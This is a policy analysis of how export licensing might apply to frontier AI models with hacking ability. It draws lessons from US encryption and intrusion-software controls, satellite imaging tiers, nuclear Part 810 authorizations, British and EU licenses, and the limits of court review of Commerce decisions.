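In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and that these drugs were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their main conclusion. If they are right, the danger comes less from the fee than from reviewers rushing to meet the deadline attached to it. An export agency with a 30-day limit should expect the same pressure to rush as the limit approaches. It could check for this by comparing later incidents involving models approved early with those involving models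 approved just before the limit.

A large developer could manage the cost. If fees on 20 models a year covered the $84 million cost of IFP's equipped center, the fee would be $4.2 million per model, about what the FDA now charges for a full application. A small developer might struggle to pay, but the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI agency could do the same.

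Hundreds of drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but under a fee system for AI, three or four developers might supply most of CAISI's income, and losing any one of them would noticeably reduce its budget. Developers should therefore pay on submission, whatever the result, at a rate fixed by law. The FDA also negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, but with so few AI companies involved, it would be safer for Congress to set CAISI's targets.

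The 2018 Act's ban on license fees would stop BIS from introducing such a charge on its own. CAISI might be able to charge for a voluntary test, but if BIS required that test for a license, the developer could argue that the charge was in effect an illegal license fee.

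## What did export controls on encryption and hacking software teach?

The United States has run a quick technical review for encryption exports since 2000. A company that wants to sell sensitive encryption abroad sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a technical description of the product, and can generally start shipping 30 days later unless BIS objects. The government adopted this system after spending most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption in the country. A later attempt to control hacking software had problems because its definition also covered tools used to repair security flaws.

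### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all its buyers were governments and armies, so the State Department licensed it as a munition, with advice from the NSA. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains why this suited ordinary business badly. Each export needed its own license, which took weeks or months. The application had to name the final customer, but companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who that was. The department could also refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere.

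Officials first tried to separate civilian encryption products from military ones by key length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992, the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security on faster approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. But no key length could separate civilian uses from military ones, because encryption strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

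The limits also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a stronger version just for customers at home was expensive.

In December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, where the bureau, now called BIS, licensed its export. The change was smaller than it looked, because the State Department's licensing staff moved with the work. President Clinton had also declared in an order, quoted in the bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries. The order let Commerce consider foreign products but did not require it to, and it kept courts from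 reviewing the question.

The government then said companies could export 56-bit encryption fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The June 2026 settlement with Anthropic was similar in that the company regained permission to export its current models partly by making promises about future ones. The encryption bargain ended early when the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

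### What changed officials' minds

The industry's main argument against the controls was foreign competition. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. An industry coalition helped pay for the survey, which did not measure how many customers bought the products. A 1996 study by Commerce and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that buyers could not measure a product's real strength, so they sometimes chose a foreign one because it was labeled as stronger.

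The losses could also spread beyond encryption to the products that included it. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than American officials allowed in exported web browsers. Brokat used that encryption to sell whole internet banking systems. By 1998 it had won half the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

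Published code was even harder to control. A federal grand jury investigated Philip Zimmermann, who had written the email encryption program PGP, for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not challenge it. Scattered volunteers wrote open-source software and shared it online, so officials had no single company to license. People also sued the government, arguing that publishing code was free speech.

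Congress probably determined the timing. In 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees that had to consider it and was headed to the House floor when the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation that let the administration avoid losing control to a new law. They add that Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support.

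Two officials denied that the new policy was a relaxation. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that his department had written the first draft, and that the old rules had become so complicated that they caused mistakes and security risks. Attorney General Janet Reno made her denial a few minutes after reading out a statement that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls".

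Hamre's account is more than an excuse, however, because the Pentagon bought a lot of commercial software and needed strong encryption in it. As long as export rules discouraged companies from building such products, the military had to pay for its own.

### The rule of January 2000

The new policy had three parts: a technical review before the first sale, reports after some exports, and licenses for sales to foreign governments. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000), a company could export any encryption product to private customers 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The rule excluded a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Companies could also export retail products to governments once the bureau had reviewed them. Anyone publishing open-source code only had to email the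 bureau a copy or the web address.

Officials raised the key-length limit for encryption exports from 40 bits to 56 and then 64, but it still lagged behind what customers wanted. They then mostly stopped relying on key length and looked mainly at the kind of product and buyer. Compute thresholds for AI models have the same weakness as key-length limits.

The bureau processed 1,094 license applications for encryption in fiscal 2000, 37% fewer than the year before. It denied nine and returned 243 without a decision. Between January 14 and the end of September, it processed 680 requests for technical review, or about 80 a month.

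In June 2000, European governments agreed to end encryption controls on trade among themselves and with several close partners. This put American companies at a disadvantage because they still had to wait 30 days to export, while their European competitors did not. The United States responded in October by letting companies export most products to 23 countries as soon as they had notified the bureau.

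### How the encryption exception works today

BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the current rules, which sort products by sensitivity.

| Export | Before shipping | Earliest shipment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products, including most mass-market software | The company classifies the product itself | At once | An annual report, due February 1 |
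| Specified components and tools, such as encryption chips, code libraries and forensic software | A classification request with a technical questionnaire | After 30 days, or at once to a list of favored countries | Sales reports twice a year for some products |
| The most sensitive products, such as network penetration tools, sold to private buyers | The same request | Usually after 30 days, or at once to favored countries | Sales reports twice a year |
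| Penetration tools for government buyers outside the favored countries | An individual license application | When BIS approves it | Whatever the license requires |

A company that sells an ordinary product first checks that none of the sensitive categories describes it. It can then export the product immediately and list it in the next annual report. It only has to list each product once, and a company with nothing new to report just sends an email saying so. The reports go to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

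For a sensitive product, the company sends BIS a completed questionnaire about how the encryption works. If 30 days pass without an objection, the company may export under the exception. The approval covers the product, so the company does not need to apply again for each customer. Twice a year, it reports its sales, including the names and addresses of direct buyers and resellers.

BIS can pause the 30-day period if it needs more information, or for any other reason necessary to classify the product accurately. Diffie and Landau complained about similarly vague wording in the 2000 rule, because officials could use it to delay some companies more than others. BIS can also ask technical questions after the 30 days. A company that does not answer within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, can lose the right to use the exception for that product.

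Most updates do not need a new BIS review. A company can patch or upgrade its product without one as long as it does not change the encryption functions or other features on which the approval depends. If the only change is a longer key, the company just has to certify this before it exports the new version.

American companies may also share encryption with their foreign employees for internal work without review, with limits for nationals of a few embargoed countries. The June 2026 letter included no such exception for Anthropic's foreign staff.

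BIS requires an individual license for items including penetration tools, encryption source code and customized products when the buyer is a government outside the favored countries. For penetration tools and some other products, the exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them on a computer system without its owner's permission.

### How a definition caught the defenders

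In 2013, the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that share a list of controlled exports, added "intrusion software" to the list. They wanted to restrict tools that spies and criminals could use to break into computers. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) explains that the definition covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures.

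That definition depends on what the software does, regardless of why someone wrote it. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program that gets past the protection, to prove that the flaw is real. The product's maker needs to know how that program works to repair the flaw. The control covered the systems that deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, though not the software itself. A detailed explanation of the program sent to a foreign software company could therefore count as a controlled export.

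BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. According to Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada. BIS (2015) also proposed asking applicants for a letter explaining what their product could do. Attackers can move within minutes, so a defender who had to wait weeks for a license before warning a foreign colleague would have been at a serious disadvantage.

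BIS received almost 300 comments. The security researcher Bratus (2015) called the wording overbroad and vague, thought that the agency's published answers to common questions had solved neither problem, and predicted that the wording would damage American cyber-defense companies. Other commenters warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research. Congress called officials to testify, and in March 2016 the Commerce Secretary told industry groups that the United States had proposed dropping some of the controls, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware*.

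The United States went back to its partners instead of finishing the rule. In December 2017, they agreed to narrow the control on software and equipment to tools for "command and control" and to exclude products that only deliver ordinary updates. They also excluded technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the control into American law, effective January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

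The 2021 rule created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send these tools to most countries without a license. The exception is limited for government buyers in many countries and for private buyers in some, including China and Russia. Those private buyers can still receive tools for disclosing flaws or responding to attacks. As with encryption, an exporter cannot use the exception if it has reason to know that the buyer will attack a system without permission.

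BIS expected the rule to affect few exports. It counted 980 shipments in 2020 under existing list entries, of which 120 would need a license, but had no such figures for the new entries. Export Compliance Daily's *Revisions Needed to Limit Impact of New BIS Cybersecurity Controls, Industry Says* (2021) reported that a technology industry council called the rule a "substantial" improvement on the 2015 draft. One company still worried that it could not tell which of its security partners worked "on behalf" of a government.

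Katie Moussouris, who later read Amazon's report on Fable 5, was on the American expert group that renegotiated the control. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the June 2026 letter repeated the mistake, because a model that cannot help attackers find flaws cannot help defenders repair them. Her argument is probably right about hacking ability in general, but it does not rule out giving vetted defenders more access than the public.

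In 2015, however, the defenders saw the draft two months before the comment period closed, and the rule never took effect. Commerce did not publish a draft of the June letter, so security companies could object only after they had lost access. A coverage rule based on hacking ability could have the same problem, because it would cover many of the best defensive models. Officials would need to write in exceptions for defensive work from the start.

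### How well does this fit AI models?

Anyone who has a copy of an encryption program or an AI model can make more copies for almost nothing. Both technologies are useful to banks as well as spies, and new versions of both come out quickly. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in 1999, told reporters at the White House that there were "new products every week".

The rule on updates would suit AI safeguards particularly well. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could have added Fable 5's new classifier without waiting for another approval. The rule would be harder to apply to changes in the model itself. A software company knows whether it has changed its encryption, but a developer that trains a model further to write better code may also make it better at hacking without knowing it.

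The encryption questionnaire works because the company already knows the answers. It chose the algorithm and key length, and a reviewer can check them against the product. Reinsch said one of the most important tasks was simply deciding whether a product was retail or custom. The developer of a new AI model, however, has to test it to find out how good it is at hacking. Self-classification could still work for models that are clearly weaker than ones already on sale. For a frontier model, 30 days without an objection would mean little unless someone had tested the model during that time.

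Even for encryption, companies did not always give officials useful evidence. Hamre complained in 1999 that too many submissions were marketing material and said companies would have to bring "more than just a brochure".

Hosted access gives the government much more control than it had over encryption. Once PGP was on a foreign computer, nobody could take it back. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the security software vendor Corgea, criticizes the June controls but concedes that a hosted model is easier to restrict than published mathematics. Downloadable weights, by contrast, are as hard to recall as PGP was.

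A seller may not export anything it has reason to know will support an attack. A hosted AI provider would also have to do more than an encryption company to comply with this ban, because the provider's own logs might contain the evidence.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. Controls on frontier models would therefore also need fewer governments to cooperate, and reviewers would have fewer products to examine. But one good open model can undo much of this advantage. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the cybersecurity experts who wrote to Lutnick in June argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and one of their examples was a Chinese open model.

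The harm is different too. Strong encryption made it harder for the NSA to read foreign messages, but the agency could develop new methods. Hamre said officials wanted export reports partly for this reason, because they needed to know which products people were using. A report that arrives six months after a sale is much less useful if the product has already helped someone shut down a power grid.

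### Did the review work, or did the controls fail?

Critics of the old controls see the encryption exception as what remained after the government lost. Cato Institute's *Four Pillars Down* argued that nobody could stop software from spreading over the internet, and that foreign companies were selling encryption anyway. If so, the government accepted a 30-day review because it could no longer prevent most exports, not because the review was a good way to find dangerous ones. The review's success would then be weak evidence about how to license a technology that can still be controlled.

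The text of the 2000 rule supports the critics. It states that the purpose of the review is to classify products, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". Officials did not design this review to stop exports, so it should be quicker than one in which they might have to refuse a dangerous model.

The Commerce Department maintained in its 2001 report that the controls still achieved their purpose because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. But the department was judging its own controls, and it gave no example of a harmful export that the review had prevented. It also admitted that some encryption exports were hard to detect.

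Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, concluded that the controls had held back the spread of encryption for forty of their fifty years. The controls failed when the internet created a mass market that foreign companies could supply. Controls on a new AI model might also work for a while, but probably for far less than forty years, because open models are only months behind.

The encryption exception is better evidence of how to run a licensing system than of whether one improves safety. For more than 25 years, most exporters have been able to tell from a published rule whether they need to ask BIS, what they must send and when they can expect to ship. BIS has kept that system while adding stricter terms for government buyers and hacking tools, so a published rule can set different terms for different products and customers.

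## How do satellite imaging, nuclear and European licensing avoid case-by-case delay?

The United States licenses private imaging satellites under a rule that relaxes as foreign competitors catch up. Under American nuclear rules and the export rules of Britain and the European Union, low-risk exports have standing permission and the rest need individual review. These systems are quick when a case fits a published category. Nuclear companies whose cases didn't fit have typically waited most of a year.

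### Three tiers for satellite images

A company needs a license from the Commerce Department to operate a private imaging satellite from the United States. The license covers the whole satellite system, so the company does not apply again for each foreign customer. A small office in the department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles the applications.

Until 2020, the government tried to control the security risk of each system indefinitely, however fast the market changed, according to Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. The current rule, eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorts systems by whether customers can already get the same images elsewhere:

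- Tier 1 systems collect images that foreign companies, or others without an American license, already supply.
- Tier 2 systems collect images that only other American license holders supply.
- Tier 3 systems collect images that nobody else supplies.

Images count as available only if someone other than a government can readily and consistently get them, so images from a foreign spy satellite do not move an American company into a lower tier. Two products are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other. Officials compare sharpness, the wavelengths recorded, how often the satellite passes over and several other factors. NOAA has published the results as quarterly benchmarks, such as *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023). Applicants may also submit evidence of what competitors sell. They have good reason to look for it, and officials can check it by buying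 an image.

Every license holder must confirm once a year that the facts in its license are still accurate, and must allow inspections on 48 hours' notice. In Tiers 2 and 3, the government can also order a company to temporarily stop collecting or distributing certain images, a power known as shutter control. This makes sense even for Tier 2 images that several companies sell, because all the sellers are American and the government can give them the same order. It wouldn't make sense in Tier 1, because customers would buy from a foreign company instead.

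Only licenses for Tier 3 systems can include conditions written for one company. Commerce has seven days to decide whether an application is complete and another seven to choose the tier. The Defense and State Departments then have 21 days to propose conditions, and Commerce must decide on the license within 60 days of declaring the application complete. Before adding a condition, Commerce considers whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether the government could deal with the risk in a less restrictive way. Commerce must accept the other departments' findings on these points as final, which weakens the test.

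A special condition lasts at most a year unless extended. The year starts when the company first delivers images good enough to judge the system, or when Defense or State gets comparable images from another source. A condition therefore cannot expire before officials have seen what the satellite can do. Commerce can extend it twice, for up to a year each time. After that, only a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can keep it in force.

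Fable 5 shows how quickly an AI model could move through such tiers. When Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, no other company sold a model with comparable hacking ability, so Fable 5 would have started in Tier 3. If officials had accepted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a substitute, Fable 5 would have moved to Tier 2 on July 9, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone. OpenAI's preview for about 20 partners would not have counted, because ordinary customers could not buy the model. Fable 5 would reach Tier 1 when open models matched its hacking ability, probably between December 9 and January 9.

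Fable 5 would thus have spent 30 days in Tier 3, half the time the satellite rule allows for the licensing decision alone. An AI version of the rule could keep the tiers, but it would need deadlines set in days and special conditions that expire within months.

### What happened after 2020

The first special conditions reached their three-year limit on July 19, 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them. It lifted all the temporary conditions on one common kind of radar imaging and cut the area where it restricts some types of imaging to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. Payload's *The Future of CRSRA with Its New Director* shows a sharper radar image that the company Umbra collected as a result. The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a few conditions and must justify them again every year.

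A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping the other restrictions. The expiry date therefore worked as intended, because officials had to argue for keeping a restriction instead of companies having to argue for removing it. But NOAA did not give a detailed list of the restrictions it had lifted, since it had written each set of conditions for one company, so competitors could read only the general rule.

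The Office of Space Commerce reports that the average time to issue a license fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 days in July 2023, and credits the tiers and other improvements. According to Payload, the licensing office had four employees. It also issued very few licenses, reaching its 223rd that July, about three decades after the licensing system began. The average combines all the tiers. Defense and State alone may take 21 days to review a Tier 3 system, so most of the applications behind the 14-day average were probably simpler.

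NOAA's office for licensing remote sensing satellites is small, so it is easily disrupted. In February 2025, mass firings left it with no senior staff, and it told license holders that NOAA's lawyers would answer their correspondence (Breaking Defense, *Firings sap NOAA office responsible for licensing remote sensing satellite firms*, 2025). The administration reinstated the head of the office about a week later, but companies still worried about delays to new licenses and changes to existing ones (Breaking Defense, *As industry frets licensing bottlenecks, NOAA reinstates top commercial space officials*, 2025).

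Politicians and officials still support the basic approach. The House has passed the *Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025*, which would cut the statutory deadline from 120 days to the 60 that the regulation already sets. In March 2026, Commerce proposed a voluntary certificate for new kinds of space activity that no agency clearly regulates. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes Space Commerce Certification Process*, the department would presume approval and generally decide within 120 days.

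### How officials went around the satellite rule

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the American company Planet Labs held back new images of the Gulf, first for four days and then for 14. On April 4 it told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so. Planet would release images only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor said the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

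The government has never formally used shutter control, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). A formal order would have required the Secretary of Defense or State to make a determination, and could have bound only companies in Tiers 2 and 3. An informal request can go to anyone and does not need an end date. Officials likewise asked OpenAI informally to limit GPT-5.6. A clear published rule makes such requests easier to notice, but a company with large government contracts will still find them hard to refuse.

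The security case was much stronger for the first delay than for the indefinite one. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem, because two-week-old images show an attacker little about where troops are now. He suspected that officials extended the delay because the images were embarrassing. There was no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American vendor, and several news organizations reported that it was getting imagery from China.

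Reporters also found substitutes. The Washington Post used Iranian images to count 217 damaged or destroyed structures at American military sites, and checked those images against older Planet pictures and others from a European science satellite. The substitutes were slower to work with and often less sharp, so Planet's decision did have an effect, but it affected journalists at least as much as Iran, which had its own sources.

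Planet had lifted its restrictions by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the government was putting new pressure on satellite companies. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported on December 2 that companies were again limiting images of the Middle East, and that officials and members of Congress feared Iran would use the images to target American bases.

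### Nuclear know-how

Nuclear licensing is the closest older example of controlling the sharing of knowledge. Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations covers Americans who directly or indirectly help to produce special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) abroad. An engineer who advises a foreign reactor project may need permission even if no equipment leaves the country. An American company may also need permission to share reactor designs with a foreign employee, because Part 810 has its own deemed-export rule.

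The regulation gives a general authorization for listed countries and activities, so a company whose work fits the list can go ahead without applying. Any other work needs a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary needs the State Department's agreement and must consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Commerce and Defense, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

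Until 2015, the Energy Department listed the countries that needed specific authorization, and any country not on the list was open. It now lists the countries that are generally authorized, and any other country needs an application, as Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy* explains. The change is safer because officials cannot leave a dangerous country open by forgetting to list it, but a harmless country has to wait until someone adds it.

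Some general authorizations depend on who is involved or what the work is for. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) authorizes work by full-time employees of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and exchange programs approved by the State Department. It also has a faster route for operational safety help to civilian nuclear facilities in the United States. A company gives notice and can proceed if officials approve in writing within 45 days. A similar provision in the June letter to Anthropic could have exempted allied governments' testers.

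Companies that need a specific authorization wait much longer. GAO studied all 89 that the department granted from 2008 to 2013:

| Stage | Target | Median | Longest | Took more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 30 days | 71 days | 1,035 days | 80 of 89 |
| Review by other departments | 30 days | 105 days | 810 days | 85 of 89 |
| Final review | None | 125 days | 921 days | 86 of 89 |

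The medians add up to 301 days, or about ten months. That is only a rough guide to how long the whole procedure takes, because the median total may not equal the sum of the medians. The figures are also more than a decade old.

A likely explanation for these delays is the number of parties that have to agree. Several offices within the Energy Department take part, as do four other agencies. For some exports, a foreign government must also promise in writing not to use the technology for weapons, and American officials cannot make it answer by a deadline. Workload cannot be the main reason, since 89 authorizations in six years is about 15 a year, while BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day.

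The final stage had the longest median time and was the only one with no target. A target might not have helped, because officials missed the two targets that existed about nine times out of ten. According to GAO, the department accepted that slow decisions can create business risks for exporters.

GAO also found that the scope of Part 810 was unclear, and that companies could not rely on the department's procedure for answering questions about it. A general authorization saves no time for a company that applies for individual approval because it cannot tell whether it qualifies. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019), a group that promotes advanced reactors, proposed adding more fast-track routes between general authorization and full review.

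The most sensitive exports have unusually concrete conditions. For enrichment technology, which can produce fuel for a reactor or a bomb, eCFR requires written assurances from the foreign government, security arrangements, and terms that prevent the recipient from copying the plant. The plant also may not enrich uranium above 20% uranium-235, well below the level weapons designers normally want. About 30 days after granting an authorization, the department may give a copy of the decision to anyone who asks, although applicants can seek to protect confidential information. Companies and foreign customers can therefore learn from earlier decisions.

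### Britain's open licenses and its 20-day target

Britain has two main ways of avoiding case-by-case review. Any company can use an open general export license after registering online. An open individual license covers many shipments by one named company, but officials review the company's application first.

Britain's departure from the European Union shows how useful a general license can be. After it, companies in Great Britain needed permission to send dual-use goods to EU countries, which they had not needed before. The government published an open general license for most of this trade, so companies could register and keep shipping. Commerce published no such license with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

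After a company exports under an open license, government inspectors audit its records to see whether the exports met the license's conditions. The government can suspend or withdraw the company's right to use the license. These audits are possible because British companies have to keep records of what they sent and to whom. An audit finds a bad export only after it has happened, so open licenses suit goods for which a single mistake would not be a disaster.

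The Export Control Joint Unit, which combines staff from the trade, foreign and defense ministries, aims to decide 70% of applications for standard individual licenses within 20 working days and 99% within 60. Both periods start only once the applicant has supplied all the necessary documents.

These targets cover the slow cases, unlike the American average. The 12-week target is close to the American 90-day limit, but Britain also aims to finish most applications in about a third of that time. The government reports each year how often it met both targets. An applicant does not automatically get a license when the government misses a target.

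### The European Union's general authorizations

European Union Regulation 2021/821 sets common rules and one main list of controlled dual-use goods, but authorities in each member country issue the licenses. The regulation lets national law decide how long an individual application may take, so companies in different countries can face different deadlines for the same product.

Eight Union general export authorizations avoid much of this difference because they apply across the EU. The broadest, EU001, covers most listed goods going to a small group of close partners, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Others cover narrower cases, such as goods returning after repair, equipment for a trade fair, and some encryption products. Companies have to notify or register with their national authority, follow the conditions, and keep records for at least five years, which the authority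 can inspect.

EU007, an authorization especially relevant to AI developers, lets a company share many kinds of controlled software and technology with its subsidiaries and sister companies in countries such as India, Brazil and South Korea. The company needs an internal compliance program, and the recipients may use the technology only for the group's commercial product development. They must return and delete it when the project ends or when another company acquires the recipient. These terms would be reasonable for internal access to unreleased models.

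A company can also apply for a global authorization, which covers several products, customers or countries at once. The company normally needs an internal compliance program to get one. Officials then assess whether the company can screen its own customers, instead of reviewing each customer themselves. Hosted AI access would need a similar arrangement.

Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have added AI models to its export control list. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the old American entry 4E091. But it regulates models sold or used in Europe, and does not require permission to export them.

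European governments could still act under existing law. They can require a license for an unlisted product by telling the exporter that the product may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, to military equipment. The EU also has a provision for tools designed for covert surveillance, but it probably does not cover a general-purpose model, because the developer did not design the model to spy on people.

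A single EU member could also move first by putting AI models on its national control list, as the Netherlands did with advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. Other members could then require licenses based on that list. The listing country would still have to decide what counts as exporting a model. The regulation treats making controlled software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, but the control list generally exempts software in the public domain. Open weights would therefore probably be exempt, while the status of hosted access would remain uncertain.

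### The systems compared

The table includes BIS's ordinary licenses and its encryption review for comparison. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| System | What triggers review | Who supplies technical evidence | Deadline | Measured time | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US imaging satellites | Operating a private imaging system | The applicant, checked against images on sale | 60 days | 14 days on average (2023) | Yearly confirmation, inspections, special conditions that expire |
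| US nuclear, specific authorization | A country or activity outside the general list | The applicant, reviewed by several agencies | 30 days for each of two stages, none overall | Stage medians of 71, 105 and 125 days (2008–2013) | Conditions on use, sometimes with foreign assurances |
| British individual license | A controlled export that no open license covers | The applicant, reviewed by government advisers | Target of 70% in 20 working days and 99% in 60 | Reported yearly as the share meeting each target | Limits on goods, recipients and use |
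| British open general license | No individual review if the conditions fit | The company classifies its own goods | Registration | – | Records and audits |
| EU general authorization | No individual review if the conditions fit | The company classifies its own goods | Notice or registration | – | Records for five years, national inspections |
| US encryption review | A sensitive encryption product | The company, through a questionnaire | 30 days unless BIS objects | – | Sales reports for some products |
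| US dual-use license | The item, destination, user or use | The applicant | 90 days | 62 days on average (2025) | License conditions, with a new license for most changes |

The satellite tiers depend on an image's resolution in meters and how many times a day a satellite passes over a place. Officials can measure both, and two experts who look at the same sample should roughly agree on them. An AI model has no equivalent number, and whether one model can substitute for another depends on the task.

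Nuclear controls also rely on physical inspection. An inspector can sample uranium and measure whether it is enriched above 20%, and a country that secretly builds more centrifuges needs buildings and electricity for them. But a recipient of model weights can copy them in minutes and hide the copy on a few disks. A licence condition against copying is therefore enforceable for an enrichment plant but almost impossible to enforce for weights, unless they stay on hardware that the developer controls.

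British and European audits depend on records of individual exports. An inspector can check a shipping document against the license to see whether the goods went to the right country. Hosted access produces even better records, but only if the provider knows who its customers are. After a customer downloads the weights, the developer has a record of that one export but not of what the customer does with the weights.

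Time limits, general permissions for trusted recipients and published explanations do not require officials to measure what is being exported. Officials could set an expiry date for a special condition on an AI model even if they disagreed about how to measure the model. They could also exempt an allied government's testers by name, or publish a time target for slow cases as well as average ones. China's new registration duty for technology exports already applies without a capability test.

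## What does the law require of a licensing decision, and who can challenge it?

American law does not require the Commerce Department to publish its reasons for an export decision, and a company that thinks a decision is wrong has little chance of overturning it in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, most agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and take comments, and a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts nearly everything Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from both the comment process and this kind of court review.

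The main exception is for penalties. An exporter is entitled to a hearing before BIS fines it for ignoring a license requirement, but not before BIS imposes the requirement. A company could defy a letter like the one Anthropic received and argue its case at the penalty hearing, but few executives will want to, because a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### What a court can still review

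In 2017, BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to recipients in France and Pakistan without the required licenses. FedEx settled for $500,000, then tested the limits of section 4821 by suing over BIS's view that a courier is liable for helping with a violation even if it did not know about it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against FedEx in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Judge Millett, 2022).

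Section 4821 did not stop the court from hearing FedEx's claim that BIS had acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. But to win such a claim, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" statutory prohibition. An ordinary mistake of law or fact isn't enough. Millett quoted an earlier decision that called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and added that courts owe the government substantial deference on national security.

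If Commerce badly misjudged how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak was, its decision would probably still stand under the FedEx standard, whereas ordinary court review could have exposed the mistake.

*Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) explains that two earlier challenges to BIS's authority failed because the plaintiffs could not identify a specific command that BIS had broken. Dong thinks a challenge to the chip revenue deals would be more likely to succeed, because the Act's ban on license fees is such a command.

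According to Dong, constitutional claims also remain available because the Act does not rule them out. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows that such claims can succeed. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government also had to give the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California the record behind its actions, which the court called "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

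The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

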